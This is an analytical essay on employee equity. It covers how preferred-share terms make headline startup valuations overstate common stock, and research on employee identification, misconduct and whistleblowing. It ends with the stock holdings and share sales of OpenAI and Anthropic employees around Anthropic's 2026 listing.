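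Founders and employees usually own common shares, while investors get preferred shares. When someone buys the company, preferred shareholders can typically either take their money back before common shareholders receive anything or convert their shares into common ones. They convert if the sale price is high and take their money back if it is low.

Suppose the sensor startup has 100 million shares. Its latest investors paid $100 million for 20 million of them, or $5 each. Earlier investors paid $60 million for 30 million, and founders and employees hold the other 50 million as common shares. The press would call this a $500 million company, because the usual headline figure, the post-money valuation, is the latest share price times the total number of shares. Dana's 0.1% would seem to be worth $500,000.

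The table shows what each group would receive at different sale prices, assuming that Dana already owns her shares and that the latest investors collect first and the earlier ones second.

| Sale price | Latest investors | Earlier investors | Common shareholders | Dana's 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150 million | $100 million | $50 million | nothing | nothing |
| $200 million | $100 million | $60 million | $40 million | $80,000 |
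| $300 million | $100 million | $75 million | $125 million | $250,000 |
| $500 million | $100 million | $150 million | $250 million | $500,000 |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $300 million | $500 million | $1 million |

If the company sells for $200 million, 60% below the headline valuation, Dana gets $80,000 for her shares. That is 84% less than the headline valuation implied, and less than 0.1% of the sale price, which would be $200,000. If she still had options with an exercise price of $1.50, they would be worthless, because a common share would bring about 80 cents.

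The latest investors may still have been right to pay $5 a share. If the company has an even chance of selling for $100 million or $500 million, they get their $100 million back either way, so $5 is a fair price for their shares, ignoring the wait. But the company is worth $300 million on average, not $500 million, and a common share is worth $2.50. Even if Dana judged the company's chances perfectly, using the investors' price would lead her to value her own shares at twice what they are worth.

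### How far headline valuations overstate common shares

Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated the size of this error for 135 US unicorns, which are private companies with headline valuations above $1 billion. They collected the terms of each share class from legal filings, assumed the latest investors had paid a fair price for theirs, and used an option-pricing model to value the other classes.

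On average, the headline valuation was 48% above the model's value for the whole company. Common shares were overvalued by 56%, so $1 of common shares at the headline price was worth about 64 cents. Nearly half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion according to the model. Many had given their latest investors strong protections. Thirty percent put those investors ahead of all other shareholders, as in Dana's example, and 15% guaranteed them a minimum return if the company listed on the stock market.

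The payments company Square had given such a guarantee. In October 2014 it sold preferred shares for $15.46 each, which gave it a headline valuation of $6 billion. In the 2017 version of their paper, Gornall and Strebulaev valued the company at $2.2 billion. Many of the options Square granted around the time of that sale had an exercise price of $9.11. Employees commonly value an option by subtracting the exercise price from the latest investors' price, which gives about $6.35 here. Under the model, the option was worth $2.85.

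When Square listed in November 2015, it sold shares for $9, so those options were 11 cents short of being worth exercising. The 2014 investors received enough extra shares to have $18.56 worth of stock for each share they had bought. Square's stock later rose many times over, and employees who still held their options could have made a great deal, but that later rise doesn't make $6.35 the right estimate in 2014.

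A private company's headline valuation can rise while its actual value falls. In 2008, after several failed launches, SpaceX raised money at a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it promised the new investors twice their money back. Gornall and Strebulaev estimate that the company's value had fallen by 67%. An employee who expected past gains to continue, as many 401(k) participants seem to, would have been extrapolating from the higher valuation when the company had lost value.

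Professional investors make the same mistake. Most mutual funds that own unicorn shares record every class at the latest price. After the betting company DraftKings raised money in 2015, John Hancock's fund reported its preferred and common shares at the same price, though the preferred shares were worth 35% more by Gornall and Strebulaev's estimate. A fund has no reason to feel loyal to DraftKings, so the fact that employees overvalue their shares is poor evidence that they are attached to their company.

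These estimates assume that the latest investors paid a fair price. If they overpaid, common shares are worth even less than the model implies, and if they underpaid, common shares are worth more. Appraisals made for tax purposes can differ widely from the model. Square's $9.11 exercise price was supposed to reflect the value of a common share, but a company worth $2.2 billion with 388 million shares is worth only about $5.70 a share. Comparing her exercise price with the price investors paid can still show an employee that common shares are different from the investors' shares.

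### More shares for the same value

Even people who have the relevant figures may misread them. *Equity illusions* (Aran and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) used a survey to study what employees know about startup equity and how much cash they would give up for it. According to the researchers' 2023 Harvard Business Review article, *When It Comes to Compensation, More Equity Isn't Always Better*, participants would give up more cash when a job offer included more shares, even if the total value was the same.

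This is a mistake because 1,000 shares worth $50 each and 50,000 shares worth $1 each have the same total value, $50,000. A company can turn the first offer into the second by splitting every share into 50, which costs it almost nothing. If recruits then accept lower salaries, the company saves money without giving them anything in return.

Because the total value didn't change, loyalty, private information and faith in the company can't explain why participants gave up more salary. However, the result doesn't show that they overvalued startup equity overall. Someone willing to give up $10,000 for the first grant and $20,000 for the second could still be undervaluing both. The participants were also answering a survey, and people choosing a real job might look more carefully.

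Only 18.3% of participants understood that startup investors typically get convertible preferred shares, according to Cable. Respondents were 67.3% more likely to be wrong than right on questions about equity pay and didn't realize how little they knew, according to a passage from the study quoted by Insights@Questrom, a Boston University site. That means they got about 37% right, if every answer was either right or wrong.

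Surveys suggest that many startup employees don't look closely at their stock options. In EquityBee's *Employee Stock Options Survey 2021* (2021), 95% of Israeli respondents negotiated their salary, but only 43% negotiated the number of options. Almost 40% of those who didn't negotiate their options hadn't known that they could. EquityBee finances employees' option exercises, so it gains from convincing them that they need help, but the median grant in its survey was worth $31,500, which is enough to be worth asking about.

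### Option values at listed companies

At a listed company, the share price is public and all shareholders usually own the same kind of stock. Researchers can therefore compare what employees think their options are worth with the value given by the Black–Scholes formula, a standard model that uses the share price, the exercise price, the time left, interest rates and volatility. For an option on a $100 share with a $100 exercise price, five years left, 40% volatility, a 3% interest rate and no dividends, the formula gives about $40.

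If an employee's options would be worth $40 to a diversified investor who can trade freely, she should usually value them at less. She could therefore value them at $25 without being pessimistic about the company, but if she values them at $55, she either expects more of the stock than other investors do or misunderstands how options work.

Studies disagree about whether employees more often overvalue or undervalue their options. Abudy and Shust (2012), in *Employees’ Attitudes Toward Equity-Based Compensation*, surveyed people who had received equity pay but had no financial education. Respondents found options hard to value and usually valued them below the Black–Scholes figure. Hallock and Olson (2006) studied more than 2,000 middle managers at one large company, most of whom seemed to value their options above the Black–Scholes figure. Hodge, Rajgopal and Shevlin (2009) asked lower-level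 managers to value hypothetical options and found that they also tended to overvalue them.

The methods may explain some of the disagreement. Hallock and Olson inferred how much managers valued their options from when they exercised them, rather than asking them directly. A manager who keeps an option she could exercise for a $20 gain presumably values it at more than $20. But she may just not have looked at her account, and inertia would then make her seem to value her options highly.

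People who don't know how to value an option may also start from a number they already have, such as the share price. On the day of the grant, an employee who subtracts the exercise price from the share price gets zero, while one who treats the option as a share gets $100. The first estimate is far below $40 and the second far above it, though neither employee has expressed a view about the company. Abudy and Shust found signs of such anchoring, as did Farrell, Krische and Sedatole (2011). In Abudy and Shust's survey, 10% of respondents had inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

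### Do companies pay in options because employees are optimistic?

If employees value options at less than they cost, companies could please them more cheaply with cash. Some companies still give options to everyone, and in *Employee sentiment and stock option compensation* (2007), Bergman and Jenter proposed that they do so when employees are too optimistic. If an option costs shareholders $40 and an employee thinks it is worth $55, the company can offer it in place of $50 of salary, and both will think they have gained.

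Bergman and Jenter recognized a difficulty with this idea. An optimistic employee of a listed company can take the $50 in cash and buy its shares on the stock market, so she has no obvious reason to accept less pay in exchange for them. The company gains only if she prefers options to the shares she could buy, or if the market price is too high. Bergman and Jenter found that companies gave ordinary employees more options after the stock had done well, which is when Benartzi's research suggests that employees expect too much of it.

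A private company is in a stronger position. Dana can't buy the sensor startup's shares from a broker, so to invest in it, she has to accept the terms of its job offer.

Selection could produce the same pattern without companies taking advantage of anyone. If a startup pays $45 less in salary for each option it grants, an engineer who values the option at $25 will decline the job and one who values it at $55 will accept. The startup's staff will then be more optimistic than engineers elsewhere, even if its founders chose options only to save cash. Companies whose stock has risen may also grant more options because rivals are trying to hire their staff.

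Some employees prefer cash to equity. Jenter told the Wall Street Journal that paying people in equity was like paying them in lottery tickets and that most preferred cash, according to The Billfold's *When an Employer Offers Employees Equity Instead of Cash* (2015). During the market slump of early 2023, EquityBee's chief executive told Crowdfund Insider that 66% of startup employees would take a higher salary in exchange for fewer options, and that this share had nearly doubled. The same people might have chosen differently two years earlier, so a survey from a single year can't show whether startup employees are optimists.

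### Can competition protect employees who don't understand their options?

Cable accepts that most startup employees don't understand their equity but doubts that they need much protection, because startups compete hard for skilled workers and those workers keep joining them. He compares option agreements to the standard terms that shoppers accept without reading, and argues that market forces can keep both reasonably fair.

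He also argues that a few informed employees can protect the rest. Startups want every employee to have the same contract, because varied terms make it harder to raise money or sell the company. If enough good engineers refuse an unfair term, the company has to drop it for everyone.

Reputation may also help. Employees learn what their agreements contain when they leave or the company is sold, and they tell others. Before its stock market listing, the games company Zynga reportedly told some employees to give back part of their equity or lose their jobs, and it drew heavy criticism. Cable adds that companies often treat employees better than the contract requires. A common clause lets the board cancel options without payment when another company buys the startup, but buyers customarily pay holders of vested options at least the difference between the share's value and the exercise price.

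Cable's evidence that terms do improve includes restricted stock units (RSUs), which Facebook introduced in 2008 while still private. RSUs have no exercise price, so they keep some value even if the share price falls. Startups now switch to them on average five and a half years after founding, at a valuation of about $1 billion. Some also let employees sell a few shares before the company goes public. Cable claims only that these changes are consistent with his theory.

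But an employee with RSUs usually gets her shares only if the company lists or is sold within a set period, typically seven years. If it stays private longer, she can lose all the shares she has earned. *Regulating Startup Equity Compensation in the Unicorn Era* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024), Aran's summary of her own research, describes how companies that stay private longer shift this risk onto employees.

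Cable's argument works much better for standard terms than for the size of a grant. If an informed engineer gets the 90-day limit extended in the standard contract, Dana benefits too, but she gains nothing when he negotiates 150,000 shares instead of 100,000, because the number of shares is the one term that companies readily vary from person to person. The illusion that Aran and Murciano-Goroff found concerns this number. Competition might even make the illusion worse, if startups find that splitting their shares attracts more recruits than raising pay.

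It is also unclear how many informed employees the theory needs. In the models of consumer contracts that Cable cites, the required share ranges from 1% to 90%, depending on the assumptions. He treats the 43% who negotiate their options as a sign of an informed minority, but an employee can ask for more shares without knowing how many exist. If the test is understanding preferred shares, the informed minority is 18.3%.

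A study of more than 100,000 startup employees in Denmark, summarized in *Startup Employees Take a Hit Financially* (2021), found that most earned less than they would have elsewhere, both at first and in the long run. Early employees earned about 10% less than similar people at large companies, partly because startups often fail and leave their staff unemployed, according to EIX, an online publication on entrepreneurship. But the Danish data include restaurants and hotels, where few employees would expect to get rich from equity. Cable also cites American research in which young workers earned more at new companies than at old ones. Some people accept lower pay because they enjoy startup work, so we can't infer from low pay or a steady supply of recruits whether employees understood the offer.

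Cable does support some disclosure, and proposes giving employees a few key facts instead of the full reports that listed companies publish. If the sensor startup gave Dana the table of sale prices above, she would know that her shares are worthless in any sale below $160 million. She would still have to judge how likely such a sale is, and the table wouldn't correct her judgment if she were too optimistic about the company.

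## How identification with an employer affects the perception of risk and misconduct

Suppose an engineer at the pump maker finds that a seal fails in testing far more often than the company tells its customers. He might blame the test equipment and never learn that anything is wrong. He might trust the result but consider a leaking pump a nuisance rather than a danger. Or he might think it dangerous and say nothing, or even help write the next brochure. Outsiders would see the same silence in each case. Better test equipment would help only if he hadn't noticed the problem, while a reward for speaking up would help mainly if he had noticed it and kept quiet.

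An employee could do any of these things because he is careless, frightened or badly informed. Psychologists have studied another possible cause, organizational identification, the degree to which people define themselves by their membership in their organization.

### Measuring identification

Researchers often measure employees' identification with their employer using a six-statement questionnaire that Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth published in 1992. Employees rate how strongly they agree that, for example, criticism of the organization feels like a personal insult, that they usually say "we" rather than "they" when they talk about it, and that its successes are their own. Someone who takes criticism of the company as an insult has a motive to find fault with the criticism. But the questionnaire doesn't cover beliefs about the company's products or accounts, so a high score is not in itself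 a sign of poor judgment.

Identification is different from job satisfaction. An engineer can like his pay and hours without thinking of the company as his own, while another can be furious with his managers because he does think of it that way. Conroy, Henle and colleagues (2016), in *Where there is light, there is dark*, cite an average correlation of 0.41 between identification and favorable attitudes at work, which means that identification accounts for about 17% of the variation in those attitudes.

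Commitment usually means wanting to stay with a company or make an effort for it. In practice it is harder to separate from identification, because some commitment questionnaires, including the one Pendleton and Robinson gave to British share owners, also cover pride and feeling part of the company. Financial interest is easier to distinguish. Dana built up $120,000 of the pump maker's stock through inertia, and she would lose money in a scandal even if she felt nothing for the company.

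### Willingness to mislead people for the company

Most psychological research on the subject measures how willing employees are to take part in misconduct. In *Unethical Behavior in the Name of the Company*, Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) conducted two field studies of unethical pro-organizational behavior, their term for unethical acts that could benefit the employer. Their questionnaire includes the statement that, if it would help the organization, "I would misrepresent the truth to make my organization look good." Someone who agrees with this knows that the claim would be false, so the answer can't show whether identification stops people from noticing problems or makes the problems seem less serious.

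Umphress and colleagues found that strongly identified employees were more likely to act unethically for the company when they also believed strongly in reciprocity, the idea that people should return favors. They suggest that these employees may expect the company to reward them later. Believing in the company's mission did not seem to be enough by itself, according to *Professor: Why employees do bad things*, a report on the research by the Utah broadcaster KSL. Similarly, in Pendleton and Robinson's survey, stockholdings were related to feeling obliged to the company but not to commitment.

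Employees who identify more strongly with their employer are, on average, slightly more willing to act unethically for it. Dadaboyev, Paek and Choi (2023), in *Do gender, age and tenure matter when behaving unethically for organizations*, combined 31 samples covering 8,861 people and estimated a correlation of 0.19, with a margin of error from about 0.13 to 0.25, after correcting for imprecise questionnaires. If a company's employees were split into halves by how strongly they identify with it, a correlation of this size would mean that about 56% of the more identified half were more willing than the typical employee to act unethically for the company, compared with 44% of the less identified half. The relationship was somewhat stronger among men but did not depend on age or length of service.

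Employees who mislead customers for the company may also be helping themselves, since a salesman who hides a defect can earn a bonus. Steele, Rees and Berry (2024), in *The Role of Self-Interest in Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, pooled earlier studies to compare the two motives. Unethical acts for the employer had an average correlation of 0.09 with traits and attitudes associated with wanting to help others or the organization, and 0.33 with those associated with self-interest. Loyalty therefore seems to be the weaker motive, although the two can operate together.

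A newer and much larger review, *A Meta‐Analysis of Employee Unethical Pro‐Organisational Behaviour*, covers 410 studies and 140,808 people. It distinguishes influences that attract people to their organization from influences that put them under stress. Both were related to more unethical behavior meant to help the employer. Identification better explained the relationship for attraction, while moral disengagement better explained it for stress. Moral disengagement is the habit of excusing conduct one would normally condemn, perhaps because every competitor does the same. It is the closest this research comes to measuring whether employees underestimate how serious a problem is.

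These studies don't establish that identification causes the behavior. Luan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the antecedents of unethical pro-organizational behavior (UPB)*, found that job satisfaction was also related to the behavior. Satisfied employees tend to identify with their employer, so satisfaction could explain some of the link. The behavior could also strengthen identification. An employee who has already misled a customer may find it more comfortable to believe that the company deserved his help.

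Researchers can't easily create attachment to an employer in a short experiment, so *Unable to Resist the Temptation to Tell the Truth or to Lie* measured people's existing identification and examined how they behaved when their self-control was low. It combined a survey of 1,269 employees with an experiment on 71 students, whose organization was their university. When self-control was low, strongly identified people became more dishonest on the organization's behalf, and weakly identified people became less dishonest. The researchers suggest that people who identify with a group have a first impulse to help it, while other people's first impulse is to tell the truth.

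The result is tentative because the experiment was small, lying for a university may differ from lying for an employer, and psychologists dispute whether self-control runs down in the way the researchers assumed. Participants' identification also predated the experiment, so other differences between strongly and weakly identified people could explain the result.

### How often employees expose fraud

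Unlike questionnaires, records of corporate fraud show what employees actually did. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 cases at US companies with at least $750 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits and removed those that looked frivolous, such as those a judge had dismissed or the company had settled for under $3 million. They then read about 800 news articles per case to find out who had first exposed the problem.

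Employees exposed the fraud in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission in 7% and shareholders in 3%. Dyck and colleagues explain that employees come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while an outside investigator has to look for it. People with access to inside information were 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud than people who relied on public information, although this difference disappeared when larger cases were given more weight.

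The 17% figure could be too low, because some of the journalists and analysts who got the credit may have had a secret tip from an employee. The researchers also gave credit only to whoever set events in motion. At Enron that was the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, who had taken her doubts to the chairman.

Still, large companies employ thousands of people, and in most cases none of them was the first to expose the fraud. Differences in rewards help show whether employees didn't know about the fraud or kept quiet. Under the False Claims Act, people who report a fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30% of the money it recovers. Such frauds are more common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries.

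If employees kept quiet only because they hadn't noticed anything, a reward should make little difference, so the gap between healthcare and other industries suggests that many employees in those other industries knew about fraud and said nothing. But the percentages imply that only about two dozen of the 216 cases were in healthcare, and that employees exposed roughly ten of them. Ordinary staff may also recognize false medical bills more easily than false accounts, and a reward could encourage people to look for fraud as well as report it.

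Employees had good reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to attachment to the company. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, the person claimed to have been fired, pushed out or given very different duties as a result. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Successful whistleblowers who sued under the False Claims Act collected an average of $46.7 million, but this money was available only when the government was the victim. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave employees in 2002 made any difference.

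### Stock options and silence

A company can also give employees a financial reason not to report misconduct. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) studied stock options at companies accused of misreporting their finances in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. False accounts usually make a company look more successful than it is, which raises the share price and makes options more valuable. An employee who exposes the fraud reduces the value of her own and her colleagues' options.

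The sample included 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). While misreporting, these companies granted ordinary employees options on an average of 2.49% of their shares, compared with 1.62% at similar companies, according to CFO. That is 54% more, but Fortune gives a difference of only 14%, presumably after adjusting for other company characteristics. The misreporting companies also granted more options than they did in the years when they reported honestly.

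Among companies that misreported, those that avoided whistleblowing allegations had granted options on 2.44% of their shares during the misreporting, compared with 1.37% at those where an employee blew the whistle. Call and colleagues see this as evidence that options discourage whistleblowing. Because the study counts allegations, it can't show whether employees accepted money to keep quiet or never noticed the fraud.

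The gap also seems too small to keep many employees silent. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees and 100 million shares trading at $20. Options on an extra 1.07% of the shares would give the average employee 214 more options. In Dyck and colleagues' cases, the share price fell by an average of 20% in the two days around when the fraud was exposed, which here would be $4. If the exercise price is $15, each employee's extra options would lose $856 in value. A worker who fears being fired already has a much stronger reason to stay silent. If the company had only 500 employees, the loss would be $8,560 each, so the incentive could matter more at companies with fewer employees relative to their value.

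There are other explanations for the pattern. False accounts can raise a company's stock price, and Bergman and Jenter found that companies give ordinary employees more options after the stock has done well. A company hiding poor results may also be short of cash and pay its staff with options. If the percentages count every option granted during the fraud, an early whistleblower would lower the total by ending the fraud sooner. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published critique, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial" and asks for more research on employees' motives.

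All the companies in the sample were eventually caught or at least sued. If stock options sometimes kept everyone quiet permanently, those frauds would be missing from the data, and the true effect would be larger than the study's estimate.

Stock could also encourage people to report fraud. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* describes an argument that executives who own stock should want to stop a fraud before it does more damage. It also cites research by Rose, Brink and Norman in which unrestricted stock made whistleblowing less likely. One possible reason is that an executive who is free to sell can gain from a delay by selling before the news breaks. If she has to hold the stock for another five years, the fraud will probably come out while she still owns it, so she has more reason to stop it early.

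### When attached employees speak up

People who care about a company may be the most likely to tell it that something is wrong. An engineer who identifies with the pump maker he works for has more reason to worry about a seal that could injure a customer and ruin the company's name than one who is willing to ignore the problem or look for another job. Conroy and colleagues cite an average correlation of 0.29 between identification and desirable behavior at work, which is larger than Dadaboyev and colleagues' estimate for unethical behavior. Desirable behavior includes doing more than the job requires, but the figure doesn't measure how often attached employees raise concerns.

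Fraud records probably miss much of what attached employees report. If the engineer tells his manager about the seal and the company fixes it, there is no lawsuit or newspaper story, so the case never enters a sample like Dyck and colleagues'. In many of the cases that do enter, nobody spoke up or managers ignored those who did. Silence will therefore look more common in these records than it is at work generally.

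Whether an attached employee reports a problem probably depends on what she thinks will help the company. If she expects managers to fix it, reporting it is a way of being loyal. If she expects them to ignore it and thinks publicity would cost her colleagues their jobs, loyalty could keep her quiet. Her other values matter too, since an employee who identifies strongly with her employer can also have a strong moral identity, which means seeing herself above all as a moral person. Parkinson's *Relational Influences on Unethical Pro-Organizational Behavior*, another pooled analysis, found that identification generally increased unethical behavior for the employer, while moral identity reduced it.

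Employees can review their employer anonymously on Glassdoor with little risk to themselves. Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the Bottom*, found that the text of these reviews helped to identify companies with a high risk of misconduct, which suggests that staff often notice something wrong well before the authorities do. But former employees and people with a grievance write many of the reviews, so the warnings may come mostly from people who don't identify with the company. The reviews don't show whether its most attached employees had noticed the same problems.

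The research on identification relies heavily on self-report. Employees typically rate their own attachment and willingness to deceive, and they may not act as they say they would. Some will hide their willingness to lie, and if attached employees do this more, to make themselves and the company look good, the true relationship could be stronger than 0.19. It could also be weaker, because people who tend to agree with any statement will score high on both questionnaires. The fraud studies avoid this problem by using public records, but those records don't show how attached the employees felt.

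Neither kind of study shows whether employees consider their company's problems less serious than outsiders do. Researchers could test this by describing the same defect to staff at two rival pump makers, telling half of each group that their own company made the pump and the other half that the rival did. Suppose both groups rated the defect's seriousness at 7 out of 10 when the rival made the pump but at 5 when their own company did. Better knowledge of pumps could not explain the difference, and the two groups could not both be right that their own company's defect was milder. If the difference was largest among employees who identified most strongly with their company, attachment would be a likely cause.

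## What AI company employees hold and how much they have sold

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, pay their staff partly in stock. OpenAI's stock awards in 2025 averaged $1.5 million per employee across roughly 4,000 employees, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). Both companies have let employees sell some of their shares, but only some of those sales are public, and there is very little public information about why employees kept the rest.

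### Sales while the companies were private

In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of vested shares to outside investors through a tender offer. About 75 of them sold the company's maximum of $30 million each, according to *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender* (Smalera, 2026), which draws on reports by the Wall Street Journal, Bloomberg and CNBC. Those 75 would have received about a third of the money, and the other sellers an average of about $8 million each.

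When the sale closed, news organizations reported that it valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Some reports from May 2026 put the valuation at about $400 billion, but the figure reported at the time of the sale is more likely to be right.

These numbers don't show what fraction of employees chose to sell. Some of the 600 had already left OpenAI, and some of its 4,000 staff probably had no vested shares to offer. The numbers also don't show how much the 75 largest sellers wanted to keep, because the limit may have stopped them from selling more.

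OpenAI held at least eight such sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion, according to HR Reporter's *AI liquidity*, a summary of reporting by The Information. In June 2026, OpenAI was planning another at a valuation of $730 billion. The article's headline says that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic cashed out $14 billion, but that total includes sales by early investors.

Anthropic is younger and has held fewer sales. It first bought back shares from employees in May 2025, after investors valued it at $58 billion. In April 2026 it completed a tender offer at a $350 billion valuation. Employees reportedly offered fewer shares than buyers were willing to buy, because the employees preferred to keep their stock. Smalera doesn't say how large the shortfall was, so perhaps most employees sold slightly less than they were allowed to, or perhaps hardly any sold.

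### The listing and the limits on selling

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. That price valued it at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees could still acquire through options. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares at the offer price. The seven founders were the only existing shareholders who sold in the offering, and they received about $280 million each. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sold about 1.4% of his shares, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026).

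The table combines the prospectus terms reported by Novaknown and Financial Express with the company's trading policy, as described by Mint.

| Who | When they can sell | How much |
|---|---|---|
| Employees other than founders | From the first day of trading | Up to 10% |
| Employees other than founders | After the results for 2026, due early in 2027 | Up to another 35% |
| Employees other than founders | Later | Mostly through trading plans fixed in advance |
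| Founders | After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or after 180 days if sooner | Up to 29% |
| Founders | After the results for the third quarter of 2027, or after 365 days if sooner | The rest |

An employee with a 10b5-1 trading plan, named after a US securities rule, commits in writing to the number of shares, the price and the date of a future sale. Companies usually require only senior executives to use these plans. Anthropic's employees will be able to set one up during a five-day window around each quarterly earnings report. Many will then have to wait 60 days before their first sale, twice the legal minimum reported by Mint.

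Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises Anthropic employees, told Business Insider that the policy could make it easier for executives to discuss internal financial information with staff. If so, employees will know more about the company but find it harder to trade on that knowledge. A sale under one of these plans will reflect what the employee believed at least two months earlier. In Agrawal and colleagues' study of departures, employees' information advantage had faded after about three months, so researchers may struggle to detect such an advantage in Anthropic employees' sales.

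The stock opened at $111.50, closed its first day at $97.17 and had fallen to $81.91 by the close on November 24. It fell as low as $73.85 before recovering to close at $111.78 on December 2, and it traded above $123 the next day, according to MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Price Up 8.3%* and earlier reports. An employee who sold shares under the 10% allowance could therefore have received very different amounts depending on the day.

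### What is known about employees' sales since the listing

Nobody has published a total for employees' sales. Directors and top executives must report their trades, but ordinary employees don't have to. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that it was unclear how many employees could use the 10% allowance or how many had used it.

The prospectus gives only the maximum that could be sold under this allowance, 315 million shares. The allowance also covers former employees, consultants and directors other than the founders. By December 1, about 280 million Anthropic shares were being traded on an average day. Even if everyone had sold the full 10%, that would have been little more than one day's trading, so trading volume can't be used to estimate how much they sold.

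The fall in the share price can't either. Gulf News reported that investors worried about heavy insider selling on November 20, but shares in other AI companies were falling that day too.

The best-documented sale by an employee is by Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer. On November 27 he exercised options on 830,000 shares at about $1.30 each and sold the shares for $75 million (Rao, 2026, *SEC Form 4*). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock* called this a 29% decrease in his ownership, but that percentage leaves out his options. He still had 12.6 million options and 2 million shares and stock units, so he had sold about 5% of the total.

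Rao kept about 95% of his stake, but he may have sold nearly all he was allowed to sell. The vesting schedule in the filing implies that about 8.5 million of his options had vested before the sale, and the 830,000 he sold were just under 10% of those. That would have put him close to the 10% limit if it applied to vested holdings.

### How much employees own

Anthropic employees' options had paper gains of $119 billion on September 30, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to the company's prospectus, as reported by Reuters and relayed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A paper gain is the value of the shares minus the exercise price, which averaged $2.91. Anthropic was still private on that date, so the figure depends on an assumed share price. It is before tax and excludes shares that employees already owned.

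The prospectus doesn't disclose individual holdings. Outside firms have estimated them from public information and financial models, but Reuters could not verify the estimates. The estimates seem to conflict partly because the firms count different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Sacra, a research firm | Current and former employees with at least $1 million of vested equity before tax, if the company is worth $1.35 trillion | About 2,800 |
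| Hill, a marketplace for private shares | Employees with more than $1 million of equity | About 5,100 |
| Hill | Employees with more than $10 million of equity | About 2,800 |
| Hill | Employees other than founders with at least $100 million of equity | 598 |

The two figures of 2,800 match by coincidence. Most of the difference between Sacra's 2,800 millionaires and Hill's 5,100 probably comes from vesting. Anthropic had around 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four-fifths of the staff had worked there for less than two years. Many of them could have been granted over $1 million of stock but not yet have vested that much.

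*Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) gives a lower count of the richest employees, at least 400 early hires worth $100 million or more.

Estimates of the total differ even more. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the total at $232 billion for about 5,300 employees, an average of $44 million each. Four days later, *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) reported that staff had gained $430 billion.

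These two totals may cover nearly the same shares. If the $232 billion total uses the $83 offer price and excludes the founders, those shares were worth $272 billion at the first day's closing price. Adding the founders' remaining shares, worth about $161 billion at that price, brings the total to $433 billion. The prospectus also supports a figure closer to the lower total for holders other than the founders. If 315 million shares were 10% of what employees and other insiders held, they held about 3.15 billion shares, worth $261 billion at $83.

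### What keeping the shares reveals

Employees who turned down Anthropic's April offer saw their shares rise about 3.7-fold in seven months. The company's valuation rose more, from $350 billion to about $1.5 trillion, because it also includes the new shares sold to investors in May and at the listing, which make up roughly an eighth of the company.

Employees might have kept their shares and made this gain because they had good private information, because they were far too optimistic but got lucky, or because they never read the email about the offer. A single rise in one stock can't show which explanation is right, however many employees kept their shares.

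They could also have thought $350 billion was too low without private information or unusual faith in the company. That valuation came from a funding round earlier in the year, and Anthropic's revenue was growing fast. On May 28, less than two months after the offer, the company announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money. Employees who refused to sell in April may have agreed with professional investors. Those who expected the company to go public soon had another reason to wait, because they could then sell at a market price.

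Tax can also make it worthwhile to wait before selling. An employee who exercises options and sells the shares at once generally pays ordinary income tax on the gain, at federal rates of up to 37%. With some kinds of options, holding the shares long enough lowers the top rate to 20%, before other taxes. On a gain of $1 million, that could save her $170,000, though a large fall in the stock would lose her more than that. Some employees, however, owe tax when they receive their shares and have to sell some to pay it.

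Other employees plan to give their shares away. Those hired before May 17, 2024, can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three times as much, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. A $1 million pledge therefore directs $4 million to charity, while selling the stock and donating the cash without a match would provide at most $1 million. An employee might keep a large holding for this reason even if she expected the price to fall somewhat.

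Employees hired after that date can pledge only a quarter of their shares, for a one-to-one match. This difference could allow a test similar to the one Choi and colleagues ran at the American retailer. If people hired in early May 2024 sell much less than people hired in late May, the more generous match is probably the reason, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Only Anthropic and its plan administrators would have the records needed to check this.

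Some employees may have all the cash they need. Someone with $40 million of stock who sells 10% gets $4 million before tax, and may not care much about getting more. Her remaining stock could still collapse, but that would harm her far less than Enron's collapse harmed its pipeline workers, who had counted on their stock to pay for retirement.

The selling rules are enough to explain much of the remaining concentration. If an employee with no other savings sells the full 10% and then the full 35%, and invests the proceeds elsewhere, she still has at least 55% of her wealth in Anthropic stock if its price doesn't change, and more after tax. Her wealth would be about as concentrated as Dana's was at the pump maker, although Dana could have sold all her stock and never did.

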